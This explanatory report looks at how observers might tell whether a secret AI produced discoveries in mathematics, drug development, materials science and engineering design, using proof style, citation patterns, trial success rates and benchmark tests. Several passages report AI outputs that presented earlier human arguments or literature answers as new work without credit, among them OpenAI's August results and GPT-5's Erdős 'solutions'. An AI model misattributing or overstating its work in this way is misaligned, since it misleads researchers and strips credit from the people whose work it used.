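An author can reword every sentence of a proof without changing the argument. The argument also involves choices, such as which earlier theorems to use, which intermediate claims to prove separately and how often to go back to the definitions. If AI systems make these choices differently from people, a proof could still show which of them produced it after rewording has removed every phrase that a text detector looks for. After paraphrasing, classifiers recognised AI ideas in computer science only slightly better than chance. Proofs may suit this kind of test better, because anyone can list and count the earlier results a proof uses.

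### Euclid proved again by AI

Euclid's *Elements*, written in thirteen books around 300 BC, derives 465 propositions in a fixed order from 132 definitions, 5 postulates and 5 "common notions", or general axioms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write their own proofs of all 465. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but not the human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers compared the models' citations with those recorded for Thomas Heath's English translation.

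They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose a human proof cites Propositions 4, 5 and 13, and an AI proof of the same theorem cites Propositions 4 and 13, a definition, a postulate and a common notion. The lists share two of their six distinct items, so their similarity is 0.33. If a second AI proof cites the same items as the first except the common notion, the two AI lists share four of five distinct items and have a similarity of 0.8.

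The Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 to each other and 0.37 to the human proofs. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of citations in the human proofs. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". Their clearest example is Proposition 18 of Book V, on proportions. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works directly from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs share no citations.

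These figures show that Opus is consistent and differs from Euclid, but not that it differs from human mathematicians in general, because nobody asked a second person to prove the propositions in the *Elements*. Two modern geometers working separately might also reach a similarity of only 0.37. The 0.68 comes from comparing one model with itself, although Li and colleagues report that different models also tended to agree with each other more than with Euclid.

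Citing habits explain a good part of the gap. The models were told to record everything they used, but the human proofs leave a lot unstated. The human record cites only 60 of the 142 definitions, postulates and common notions. An AI judge, whose verdicts two of the researchers partly checked, found that about 73% of Opus's proofs followed the same route as Euclid's, mostly with a different level of detail in the citations.

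The totals support this reading. The human proofs contain 1,889 citations, and the Opus runs averaged about 3,575. Applying the percentages above to these totals gives about 1,640 citations of theorems in the human proofs and 2,150 in an average Opus run, and about 250 and 1,430 citations of definitions and axioms. Opus therefore cited established theorems more often than Euclid did, and also cited many basic facts that he took for granted.

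When Li and colleagues looked only at the theorems the proofs used, not definitions or axioms, the models still tended to choose theorems from further back in the work. This difference is harder to explain by citing habits.

The researchers also tried to change GPT-6 Astra's style through its instructions. Telling it to prefer later, established theorems made almost no difference (0.047 standard deviations). Giving it a table of theorem statements from earlier books made its citations slightly more like Euclid's, but 42 to 48% of them were still to definitions and axioms. The habit of citing definitions and axioms seems to come from the model rather than from one particular prompt. These results don't show how much of that habit would remain after a person revised the proof.

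The models also differed in how often they took a different route from Euclid. GPT-6 Astra did so in 161 propositions, Fable in only 34, and Opus in 119 to 138, depending on the run. GPT-6 Astra and Fable are both newer and more capable than Opus, so greater ability did not change style in a consistent direction, and an observer cannot work out from public models how a stronger secret one would write proofs. Length was no more reliable a guide, since Fable's proofs averaged 702 words and GPT-6 Astra's 375, compared with 314 for Heath's text.

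The *Elements* is also an unusual test because it was almost certainly in all three models' training data, and every result they could cite was on a numbered list. Research mathematicians choose from thousands of papers and have read only some of them, so two mathematicians' citations may differ simply because they know different literature.

### Wasted steps in formal proofs

Formal proofs leave less room for differences in citing habits, because a computer checks every step. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured proofs in Lean, a widely used language for writing them. The sample covered 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, with about 36,000 theorems. Aryal compared these proofs with mathlib, the human-built library, and with code from two human research efforts.

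One of the measures is how well a proof avoids repeating itself. An author can prove an intermediate claim once, name it and use it again wherever it is needed. Suppose an argument takes 20 steps and the proof needs it three times. Writing it out each time takes 60 steps. Proving it once takes 24: 20 for the argument, one for the name and three for the uses. If the proof needs the argument only once, naming it makes the proof longer, at 22 steps instead of 20. Naming an argument of *p* steps that the proof uses *u* times saves space only if

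(*u* − 1)*p* > *u* + 1.

Aryal's program first removes all the named claims from a proof and works out its size when everything is written in full, *S*. It then calculates the size with the author's own useful claims put back, *A*, and the size after naming every repeated piece that is worth naming, *G*. The share of the available compression that the authors achieved is

Σ log₂(*S*/*A*) / Σ log₂(*S*/*G*),

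with both sums taken over all the proofs in a collection. If a proof of 400 steps shrinks to 200 with the author's claims and could shrink to 100, the author has achieved one halving out of two, or 50%.

| Collection | Compression achieved, all proofs | Compression achieved, proofs without automation | Proofs that are longer with their named claims than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
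| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (AI system Gauss) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The middle column leaves out proofs that call a Lean program to settle routine arithmetic or algebra. Such a program writes a long, repetitive justification into the proof, and no author can tidy up the inside of it. Because 21% of OpenAI's proofs call such a program and only 4% of mathlib's do, comparing all proofs exaggerates the difference in style. Leaving these proofs out narrows the gap between OpenAI and mathlib from 42 percentage points to 31. The remaining gap reflects OpenAI's tendency to name claims that a proof uses only once while repeating arguments that should have been named.

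OpenAI's mix of proof steps also stayed distinctive. It was 5.8 times as far from mathlib's mix as random samples of mathlib were from the rest of the library. The ratio fell to 3.7 when Aryal counted each call to automation as a single step. Some of the remaining distance may come from subject matter, which this comparison did not control for.

Several first impressions did not survive the controls:

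- OpenAI's proofs looked much longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they used more automation. They also looked slightly more compressible, and that difference disappeared in proofs without automation.
- With the first 67 projects, OpenAI's model seemed to save more than mathlib's authors by reusing whole lemmas. With 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant.
- Unused assumptions were more common in OpenAI's proofs than in mathlib, but just as common in human research code.
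- A simple language model trained on mathlib found OpenAI's code far more surprising than mathlib's own, at 7.00 bits per token against 5.15. About three-quarters of the gap came from the names of lemmas and variables, and human research code scored 6.67.

An observer testing a new research proof should compare it with other research code rather than mathlib, whose reviewers shorten and polish proofs before accepting them. A proof that is longer with its named claims than without them is 40/13, or about 3.1, times as common in OpenAI's library as in mathlib. Against human research code, the likelihood ratio is only 40/26, or about 1.5. Someone who began with a 10% probability of AI authorship would move to 26% using the mathlib figure and to 14% using the research-code figure. Finding fifty such proofs in one project would not provide fifty times the evidence, because they share an author's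 habits.

Individual projects also overlap much more than the averages suggest. In proofs without automation, a randomly chosen OpenAI project achieves less of its available compression than a randomly chosen mathlib project about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 72% against human research projects, but Aryal had only 11 of those, all from two efforts.

Even a perfect test of formal style would identify only who wrote the Lean code, and someone else may have found the theorem. The sphere-packing collection has the lowest compression in the table, but humans discovered its theorems. Maryna Viazovska and others proved them about a decade ago, and Gauss later completed the formal version. A formal proof also may not follow the published one closely. Aryal cites a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its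 Lean version do not match.

### What specialists recognise

Specialists can look for where the ideas in a proof came from, which citation counts don't show. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists did this for two of the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026.

One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Its proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper, and Miller accused the company of research misconduct.

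The other result answers a question about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, by showing that at least one group cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler ones. The key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but when he read the proof as he would read a person's, he found it less new than it had seemed. OpenAI has since corrected its claim that there had been no progress on the ten problems for a decade.

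Most human proofs combine known ideas, so doing this doesn't mark a proof as AI-generated. The missing credit is a little more useful. A specialist who relied on Miller's argument would probably know where it came from, so a close match with an uncited paper is worth asking the named authors about. But people forget their sources, and sometimes rediscover an argument without having read it. These experts also knew they were reading the work of an AI, so their judgements don't show that they could have picked it out from among human papers.

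In another case, specialists traced examples that had no written argument. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in eighteen years. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), they searched a family of curves that starts with 17 independent solutions and found 12 more for this one. The family comes from the same geometric surface as the previous record. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, for a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later.

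In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo on the social network Mathstodon. Lozano-Robledo regretted that someone else had needed to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to reveal that they came from "exploiting human work" by Elkies and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. He does not name the examples in the quotation, but the two record curves fit his description.

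A curve is a handful of very large numbers, without prose or citations. If it was found by searching a known family, however, it still belongs to that family, and a specialist can in principle recognise the connection. Rewriting would not remove this trace, because it is in the curve itself. But the trace points to Elkies and Klagsbrun rather than to Claude. If two number theorists had published the same curves as their own work, finding this connection would have made their account more believable, since they would appear to have extended a human method.

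Johann Bernoulli is said to have recognised Newton as the author of an anonymous solution, but he already knew how Newton worked. With a secret model, nobody outside the owner's circle has earlier proofs to compare with a new one.

### Two experts rewrite an AI proof

Experts have also credited AI with a new construction. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and for decades nobody lowered the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They credit the central algorithm to Claude and describe what they did with it afterwards, so the paper shows how two leading specialists revised an AI's proof.

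An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, without human input, in a session that produced 16 million tokens. In September 2026 Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two computer scientists under a confidentiality agreement.

The algorithm is for a problem about multiplying two tables of numbers. Researchers already knew how to reduce 3SUM to this problem. One table has *N* rows and *D* columns, the other has *D* rows and *N* columns, and *D* is much smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but the algorithm has to find only about *N*²/√*D* of them. Calculating these one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* operations, and calculating the whole product takes at least *N*².

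Claude's algorithm starts from a recursive method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Schönhage found. The method splits the calculation into smaller and smaller branches, each ending in a single multiplication. The new step is to skip every branch that contributes to none of the wanted entries. This saves more than it would if each entry required separate multiplications, because with Schönhage's identity each entry has only one multiplication of its own and shares the rest with many other entries. The number of operations falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

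Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept this core but changed its presentation and parameters. Claude had also supplied its own way of getting from a related problem about triangles in networks to the table problem, but they replaced it with reductions that other researchers had already published. They left out more complicated versions with slightly better exponents, avoided specialist terminology and added results of their own. They also used the public version of Claude to help with the writing and figures and to check details.

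Suppose the same paper had not mentioned Claude. The revision replaced the reduction that may have been an example of building from the ground up. Simplifying a proof also tends to remove unnecessary intermediate claims. The bibliography is what a reader would expect from two people who know the field well. Both had worked on the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, and they had already tried, without success, to skip unneeded operations in other such methods. A colleague would have had good reason to think they had finally found the right identity to start from.

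For a paper revised this thoroughly, an observer should treat proof style as having a likelihood ratio of about 1. It would not distinguish human work from AI work, let alone a public AI from a stronger one. The model that found the algorithm was not available to the public, but the style of the finished proof does not reveal that. Anthropic had an internal model write a Lean version after the paper was complete, so signs of AI in that code would have been just as likely if two people had discovered the algorithm.

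Within weeks, Karingula and Lovett (2026) revised the proof again in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accepting weaker exponents for a shorter argument. They state the sharing as an explicit rule, in which each entry is the sum of six products from a common pool minus one private product. For a whole number *k*, a pool of 6^*k* products serves *k* × 6^(*k*−1) entries, or 6/*k* shared products per entry. Their proof takes *k* to be at least 81, so there are at least 13 entries for every shared product.

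Both revisions kept Schönhage's identity and the decision to calculate only the wanted entries. The rule, the way of counting operations and the wording are new. Karingula and Lovett also had a large group of AI agents look for simplifications, and they developed the text with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. A style test might correctly find signs of AI in their proof, but those signs would come from the revision. The idea came from another company's model, by way of two human authors.

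## Testing drug candidates and new materials

Style tests reveal little about a drug molecule or a crystal, because they need something that a person or an AI composed, such as a paragraph or a proof. An observer has to look instead at how quickly the makers found the molecule or crystal and how often their other attempts succeed. The public record is fuller for drugs than for materials, because regulators require a series of trials in people before a company can sell a drug.

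### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, typically a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists design and test molecules that act on the target until they have one worth developing, called the candidate. It then goes through animal tests and three phases of human trials.

| Stage | Where AI could help | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Finding proteins linked to the disease in data from patients' tissue | Usually nothing, occasionally a paper |
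| Finding a candidate | Designing molecules and predicting which will act on the target | Patent applications, normally 18 months after filing |
| Tests in cells and animals | Predicting which molecules will be toxic | Company announcements |
| Phase 1: safety, usually in a few dozen people | Choosing doses | Some trial registrations and results |
| Phase 2: first real test of whether the drug works | Choosing patients who are likely to respond | Trial registrations and most results |
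| Phase 3: large comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | Speeding up recruitment | Trial registrations and most results |
| Approval | Preparing the application | The regulator's decision and often its reasons |

An AI would contribute most to the discovery itself in the first two stages, and outsiders see least of those.

A patent application for a new family of drugs often describes dozens or hundreds of example molecules. The count is only a rough guide to how many the chemists made, because applicants can leave out molecules that failed, and US rules let them describe examples that nobody has made yet. Still, if a company regularly found good candidates after making only fifty molecules, an observer could reasonably ask how it chose so well.

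Time to candidate is a more popular measure. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico Medicine, which openly uses AI to find drugs, took 12 to 18 months to reach each of 22 candidates, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. But outsiders rarely know when a project began, so they have to rely on the company's account of how long it took.

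### Rentosertib

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) says AI identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, going from the search for a target to a finished molecule took about 18 months, when it typically takes four to five years. The first human trial began in 2021.

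In a Phase 2 trial of rentosertib, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Insilico announced the Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and treated the first patient in September. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each, so it can't finish before September 2027 even if every patient joins at once. By the time the Phase 3 trial started, human testing had taken more than three times as long as discovering the drug.

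If Insilico had credited its chemists instead, outsiders would have seen patents with human inventors, a first trial in 2021 and an encouraging result from a second, but they would not have known about the 18 months. The unusual target might have prompted questions, but researchers also find new targets without AI, for example by comparing the genes of sick and healthy people. Nothing in the public record of this one drug would have pointed clearly to an AI.

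### Why a surge of new drugs would be slow to appear

Human trials take so long that faster discovery makes only a modest difference to when a drug reaches patients. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median time for clinical development at ten years in 2025, up from 9.7 in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), although more companies now use AI. IQVIA blames slow recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials.

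If discovery normally takes 4.5 years and trials take ten, cutting discovery to 1.5 years shortens the total from 14.5 years to 11.5, or by about a fifth. Even finding the right molecule in an afternoon would still leave ten years of trials. A very capable AI might shorten the trials too, by choosing better doses or planning the next trial earlier, but measuring a drug's effects on people over a year would still take at least a year.

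Money is another limit. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $670.8 million for taking a cancer drug through all three phases, including the cost of failures and of capital. At that price, fifty drugs would cost about $34 billion. A better AI would reduce the cost by choosing fewer drugs that fail, but somebody would still have to recruit and treat the patients.

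A company that found fifty excellent candidates in 2026 might have most of them in human trials by 2028 but few on the market before the late 2030s. The numbers of patent applications and first human trials are therefore better evidence of a covert lead in drug discovery than approvals, which mostly reflect discoveries from more than a decade ago. Tegmark's story is realistic about this delay, since his front teams are already selling batteries and solar panels while their drugs are still in mid-stage trials.

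### Success rates in Phase 1

If an AI chose better molecules, fewer of them should fail, and the published figures suggest that openly AI-discovered drugs do better in Phase 1. The most widely quoted survey, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covered 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the survey's results, shown in the first row below. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer figure for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years.

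| Group | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, Jayatunga survey | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| Drugs in general | 40–65% | 29–40% |

Twenty-four drugs are a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 68% to 97%. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 65%, the top of the general range, the chance of 21 or more of the 24 succeeding would be only about 1.3%.

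The choice of drugs explains the gap more easily. Jayatunga's survey included old drugs for which an AI had found a new use, and these had often already been through safety tests. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies call drugs "AI-discovered" whether AI helped a little in finding the first molecule or drove the whole project. Much of the data also came from the companies. US law does not require them to register Phase 1 drug trials, so some failures may never become public.

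Another objection is that most AI programmes have worked on diseases and kinds of molecule that chemists already understand well, where safety problems are less likely. That would raise the Phase 1 success rate without making the drugs any more effective, and would be consistent with the ordinary Phase 2 results.

IQVIA's analysts addressed some of these objections by checking that each programme involved AI and comparing it with programmes at companies of similar size. Roland, a research director at the firm, still calls the sample relatively small and notes that success rates across the industry have not changed. The comparison group may also include drugs developed with undisclosed help from AI, which would hide part of any real difference.

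### Nine successes in ten

Suppose ordinary candidates pass Phase 1 half the time, and candidates from a hidden AI pass 85% of the time. If a company runs *n* programmes that each succeed with probability *p*, its chance of at least *m* successes is

P(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* programmes succeed. The middle column of the table adds a company that uses no AI but works only on well-understood targets and so succeeds 70% of the time.

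| Result | Ordinary company (50%) | Company with safe targets (70%) | Hidden AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 2 | 25% | 49% | 72% |
| At least 9 in 10 | 1% | 15% | 54% |
| At least 17 in 20 | 0.13% | 11% | 65% |

A company with a hidden AI is about 50 times as likely as the ordinary company to have at least nine of ten candidates succeed, and about 500 times as likely to have at least 17 of 20 succeed. It is only 3.6 and 6 times as likely as the cautious company to reach those results. An observer should therefore check which diseases and targets a company works on before treating a high success rate as evidence of a hidden AI.

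Few companies have run enough programmes for the test. The 75 compounds in Jayatunga's survey came from more than 100 companies, an average of less than one each. Two successes out of two give a likelihood ratio of 2.9 at best. And if a hundred ordinary companies each ran ten programmes, about one would have at least nine successes by luck.

Large drug companies have enough programmes for a statistical comparison, but a hidden AI might have contributed to only some of them. If it supplied five candidates out of twenty, the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 11.75. Chance alone typically moves the number by about 2.2, so nobody could detect the increase from one set of results.

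Even a genuine success rate of 85% would not suggest a covert lead, because companies report similar rates for drugs they openly credit to AI. Phase 2 results might be better evidence. If ten of a company's drugs entered Phase 2 with the 40% success rate of known AI-discovered drugs, the chance of eight or more passing would be only 1.2%. A company with that record would appear to understand disease far better than its competitors, whether through AI or not. But building the record would take years, and public AI would also have improved by then.

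### Predicting a new material

Predicting a new material, making it and making it useful are separate achievements. Prediction is now easy. To predict whether a proposed crystal is stable, researchers compare its calculated energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds containing the same elements. If the crystal's energy is −1.00 electronvolts per atom and the mixture's is −0.97, the crystal is stable by 0.03 electronvolts per atom. But if someone then thinks of a competing compound that lowers the mixture's energy to −1.02, the same crystal counts as unstable.

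A long list of stable materials can therefore shrink when someone checks it against more competing materials. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) checked 894 materials from an earlier dataset this way, with stricter calculations as well, and only 109 remained.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and it described 380,000 of them as stable. Berkeley Lab (2023) called the company's contribution the biggest single addition of stability data to the Materials Project, the lab's public database. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time the GNoME paper appeared, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). That is about one in 3,000, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody has tried to make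 most of the others.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri accepted that GNoME had produced a great many structures but doubted their value. They thought many were trivial variants of known materials or implausible combinations of too many elements. Silicon Republic reported that their study found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. DeepMind stood by its claims.

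An unfamiliar crystal structure may suggest that a material was proposed by computation, but it does not show that AI was used. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, sorted 167,500 known crystals into families with similar structures, using only what chemists had published by 2010, and then checked how many newer crystals fell into one of these families. The share was 60.6% for crystals that experimenters later reported, 36.4% for a sample of GNoME's predictions, and 35.8% for predictions that the Materials Project had obtained by conventional calculation.

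The test can thus distinguish crystals that people have made from crystals that exist only on a computer, but it cannot distinguish AI predictions from those of ordinary software. Chemical formulas separated AI predictions from conventional ones better, though not reliably. None of the sampled GNoME crystals had the same formula as any crystal reported since 1980, while 21.8% of the Materials Project's predictions did. But the share was only 1.9% in Alexandria, another conventional database.

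Public language models can also propose materials. Discovered Materials, a start-up, asked seven of them to find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. Its *Material Discovery Bench* reports that all seven found candidates that looked stable in calculations. The best model averaged four such candidates per run, but only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible recipe. A team could therefore publish a list of promising compounds without using a secret AI.

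### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials in powder form. Robots mix and heat the ingredients and take an X-ray pattern of the product. Software checks whether the attempt worked and changes the recipe if it didn't. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials was new. Their main objection concerned disorder. A predicted crystal has each element in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. They thought about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

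Ordered and disordered crystals can be hard to tell apart from their X-ray patterns. An ordered crystal may produce extra peaks, but these can be too faint to see if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. The critics said the A-Lab's software had not properly considered simpler explanations for its patterns. According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

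Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. The laboratory did make most of its target materials, but the evidence did not support the claim that they were new to science, which mattered most to outsiders.

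Anyone who believed the original paper would have thought that a known AI could discover more than two new compounds a day, and so would have overestimated what public AI could do. They might then have attributed a later burst of real discoveries from a human team to ordinary use of public tools.

### How often predicted compounds form

The newest test used a stricter definition of success. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They counted a compound as a success only if it formed the predicted ordered crystal and nobody had reported it before. Three compounds, all containing platinum, met both conditions. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal. In a mixture of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium,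 for example, the X-ray peak that would have shown the predicted order was missing.

Their review of earlier work shows how widely success rates vary.

| Attempt | Compounds tried | New compounds in the predicted form |
|---|---|---|
| One well-understood family of three-element compounds | 16 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides of elements with no known three-element compounds | 15 | 0 |
| Database compounds, Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 |

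The researchers in the first row used conventional calculations and chose a family of compounds whose chemistry they could predict well. If compounds formed at the rate in the last row, a team that attempted ten would make at least five only about once in 1,100 tries. At the rate in the first row, it would do so almost every time. Anyone who hears that a team made nearly everything it predicted should first find out how the team picked its targets.

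A team might also improve its results without any secret AI, by using a published model to screen out targets that are likely to be disordered. Di Gianluca and colleagues used one that estimates this likelihood from a compound's formula. It gave a probability above one-half to nine of the ten targets that came out disordered.

### From a new compound to a useful one

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called ElementsClaw that searched 2.4 million crystals for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. It picked out 68,000 candidates in 28 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers made several of the suggested compounds in the laboratory and highlighted four new superconductors, the best of which superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin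 (about −267 °C). Another compound formed as predicted but did not become a proper superconductor, probably because its vanadium atoms are magnetic and the training data did not capture that effect.

These are real discoveries, but other superconductors already work at more than ten times that temperature. Without any mention of AI, the four compounds would have been unremarkable work for a good laboratory. By contrast, nobody knows how to make anything close to the room-temperature superconducting wire in Tegmark's story.

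Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in late 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery, despite five or six years of intense activity. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* (Zhan Yuan, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI will replace materials scientists, quotes him and several others. A new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to practical use. For example, the chemist Jürgen Caro says that chemists already have more than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases, and that the difficulty is making the existing ones last in damp or impure conditions.

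A Northwestern University professor in the article is less cautious, saying that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take between six months and three years. If that becomes common, a material that reaches the market quickly will be weaker evidence of a covert lead. For now, a start-up that went from its first patent to mass production of a greatly improved battery in two years would deserve close attention. It would have had to find the material and also solve the manufacturing problems, which normally take longer.

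### Devices with strange shapes

Some engineering designs work well but look like nothing a person would draw. In 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used deep learning to design parts of wireless chips. The metal patterns looked almost random, and Sengupta said people could not really understand them. If a company released such a chip under its engineers' names, an observer might suspect AI from the shape alone.

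However, conventional software has produced strange shapes for decades. NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites went into orbit in 2006 with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary algorithm had designed it by generating many designs, simulating how well each worked, and repeatedly altering and recombining the best.

Topology optimisation, which engineers have used since the late 1980s, produces brackets and beams that look like bone. The engineer specifies the forces on a part, its attachment points and how much material it may contain. The software divides the available space into thousands of small cells and calculates how much each one contributes to stiffness. It then moves material from cells that contribute little to cells that contribute more, and repeats the process until the shape stops changing. Nobody has to think of the final shape, and the software uses no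 language model or other learned AI.

In any industry where design optimisers are common, a strange shape is little evidence of AI, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An observer can check whether a standard optimiser could have produced the design by giving one the same requirements. If it finds a similar design, there is no reason to suspect anything else. If the real device performs far better than anything the optimiser finds, AI becomes a more plausible explanation, although the company may have a more accurate simulator or a better manufacturing process.

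An outsider who can buy a device can measure its performance and cut it open, without waiting ten years for a drug trial or relying on the company's own data.

### When the record itself is unreliable

All these tests assume that the results are real. A paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows why an observer should check that first. In November 2024, a second-year doctoral student in economics posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described what happened when a large American company, supposedly with over 1,000 researchers, gave its materials scientists an AI tool. According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

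People studying AI and science had wanted exactly these figures. *Nature* covered the paper, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it. Then a computer scientist from outside the university raised concerns, as Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* reports. Acemoglu and Autor took their own doubts to the university, which held a confidential review.

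In May 2025, MIT disowned the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asking for the paper to be withdrawn. The author had left MIT by then. The university did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy, so its statement does not say that anyone invented the data. But it leaves no good reason to believe that the 44% increase happened.

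Someone who had used that figure as a base rate would have expected too much from laboratories with AI, and might have overlooked a team whose output really was unusual. The case also suggests that some or all of the discoveries in an astonishing record may not exist, a possibility to consider alongside human work, public AI and a stronger AI. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so nobody has to trust its author. A table of laboratory results can't be checked that way, and the more extraordinary the results are, the more seriously an observer should consider that they are false. It makes sense to find out whether anyone outside the company has tested a sample of a remarkable new battery material before asking who discovered it.

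## Testing whether publicly available AI could have done the work

Signs that an AI made a discovery rarely show which AI it was. The most direct test is to give public models the same problem, along with the literature that existed before the result, and record how often they solve it and at what cost. If they regularly solve it for a few hundred dollars, a secret AI isn't needed to explain the discovery. If they keep failing, undisclosed use of public AI becomes less likely, but that doesn't show that a secret AI was used, because the people named on the paper may have done the work themselves.

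### How to run the test

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for this kind of test, though it was designed to measure how well public AI handles research mathematics. Specialists contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, so no model could have learned the answers. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using only models available to the public on 28 May 2026. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts then graded the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system.

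An observer checking a published discovery can copy most of this, but because the answer is already public, the model's training data must end before the result appeared, and the model must not be able to search the web freely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that in October 2025, GPT-5's supposed solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be answers it had found in the literature. Giving the model a fixed collection of earlier papers is fairer than removing all web access, since the discoverers could read recent papers. Richard Schwartz contributed a First Proof problem that resembled a theorem he had published in 2025, and all three systems that solved it adapted his proof.

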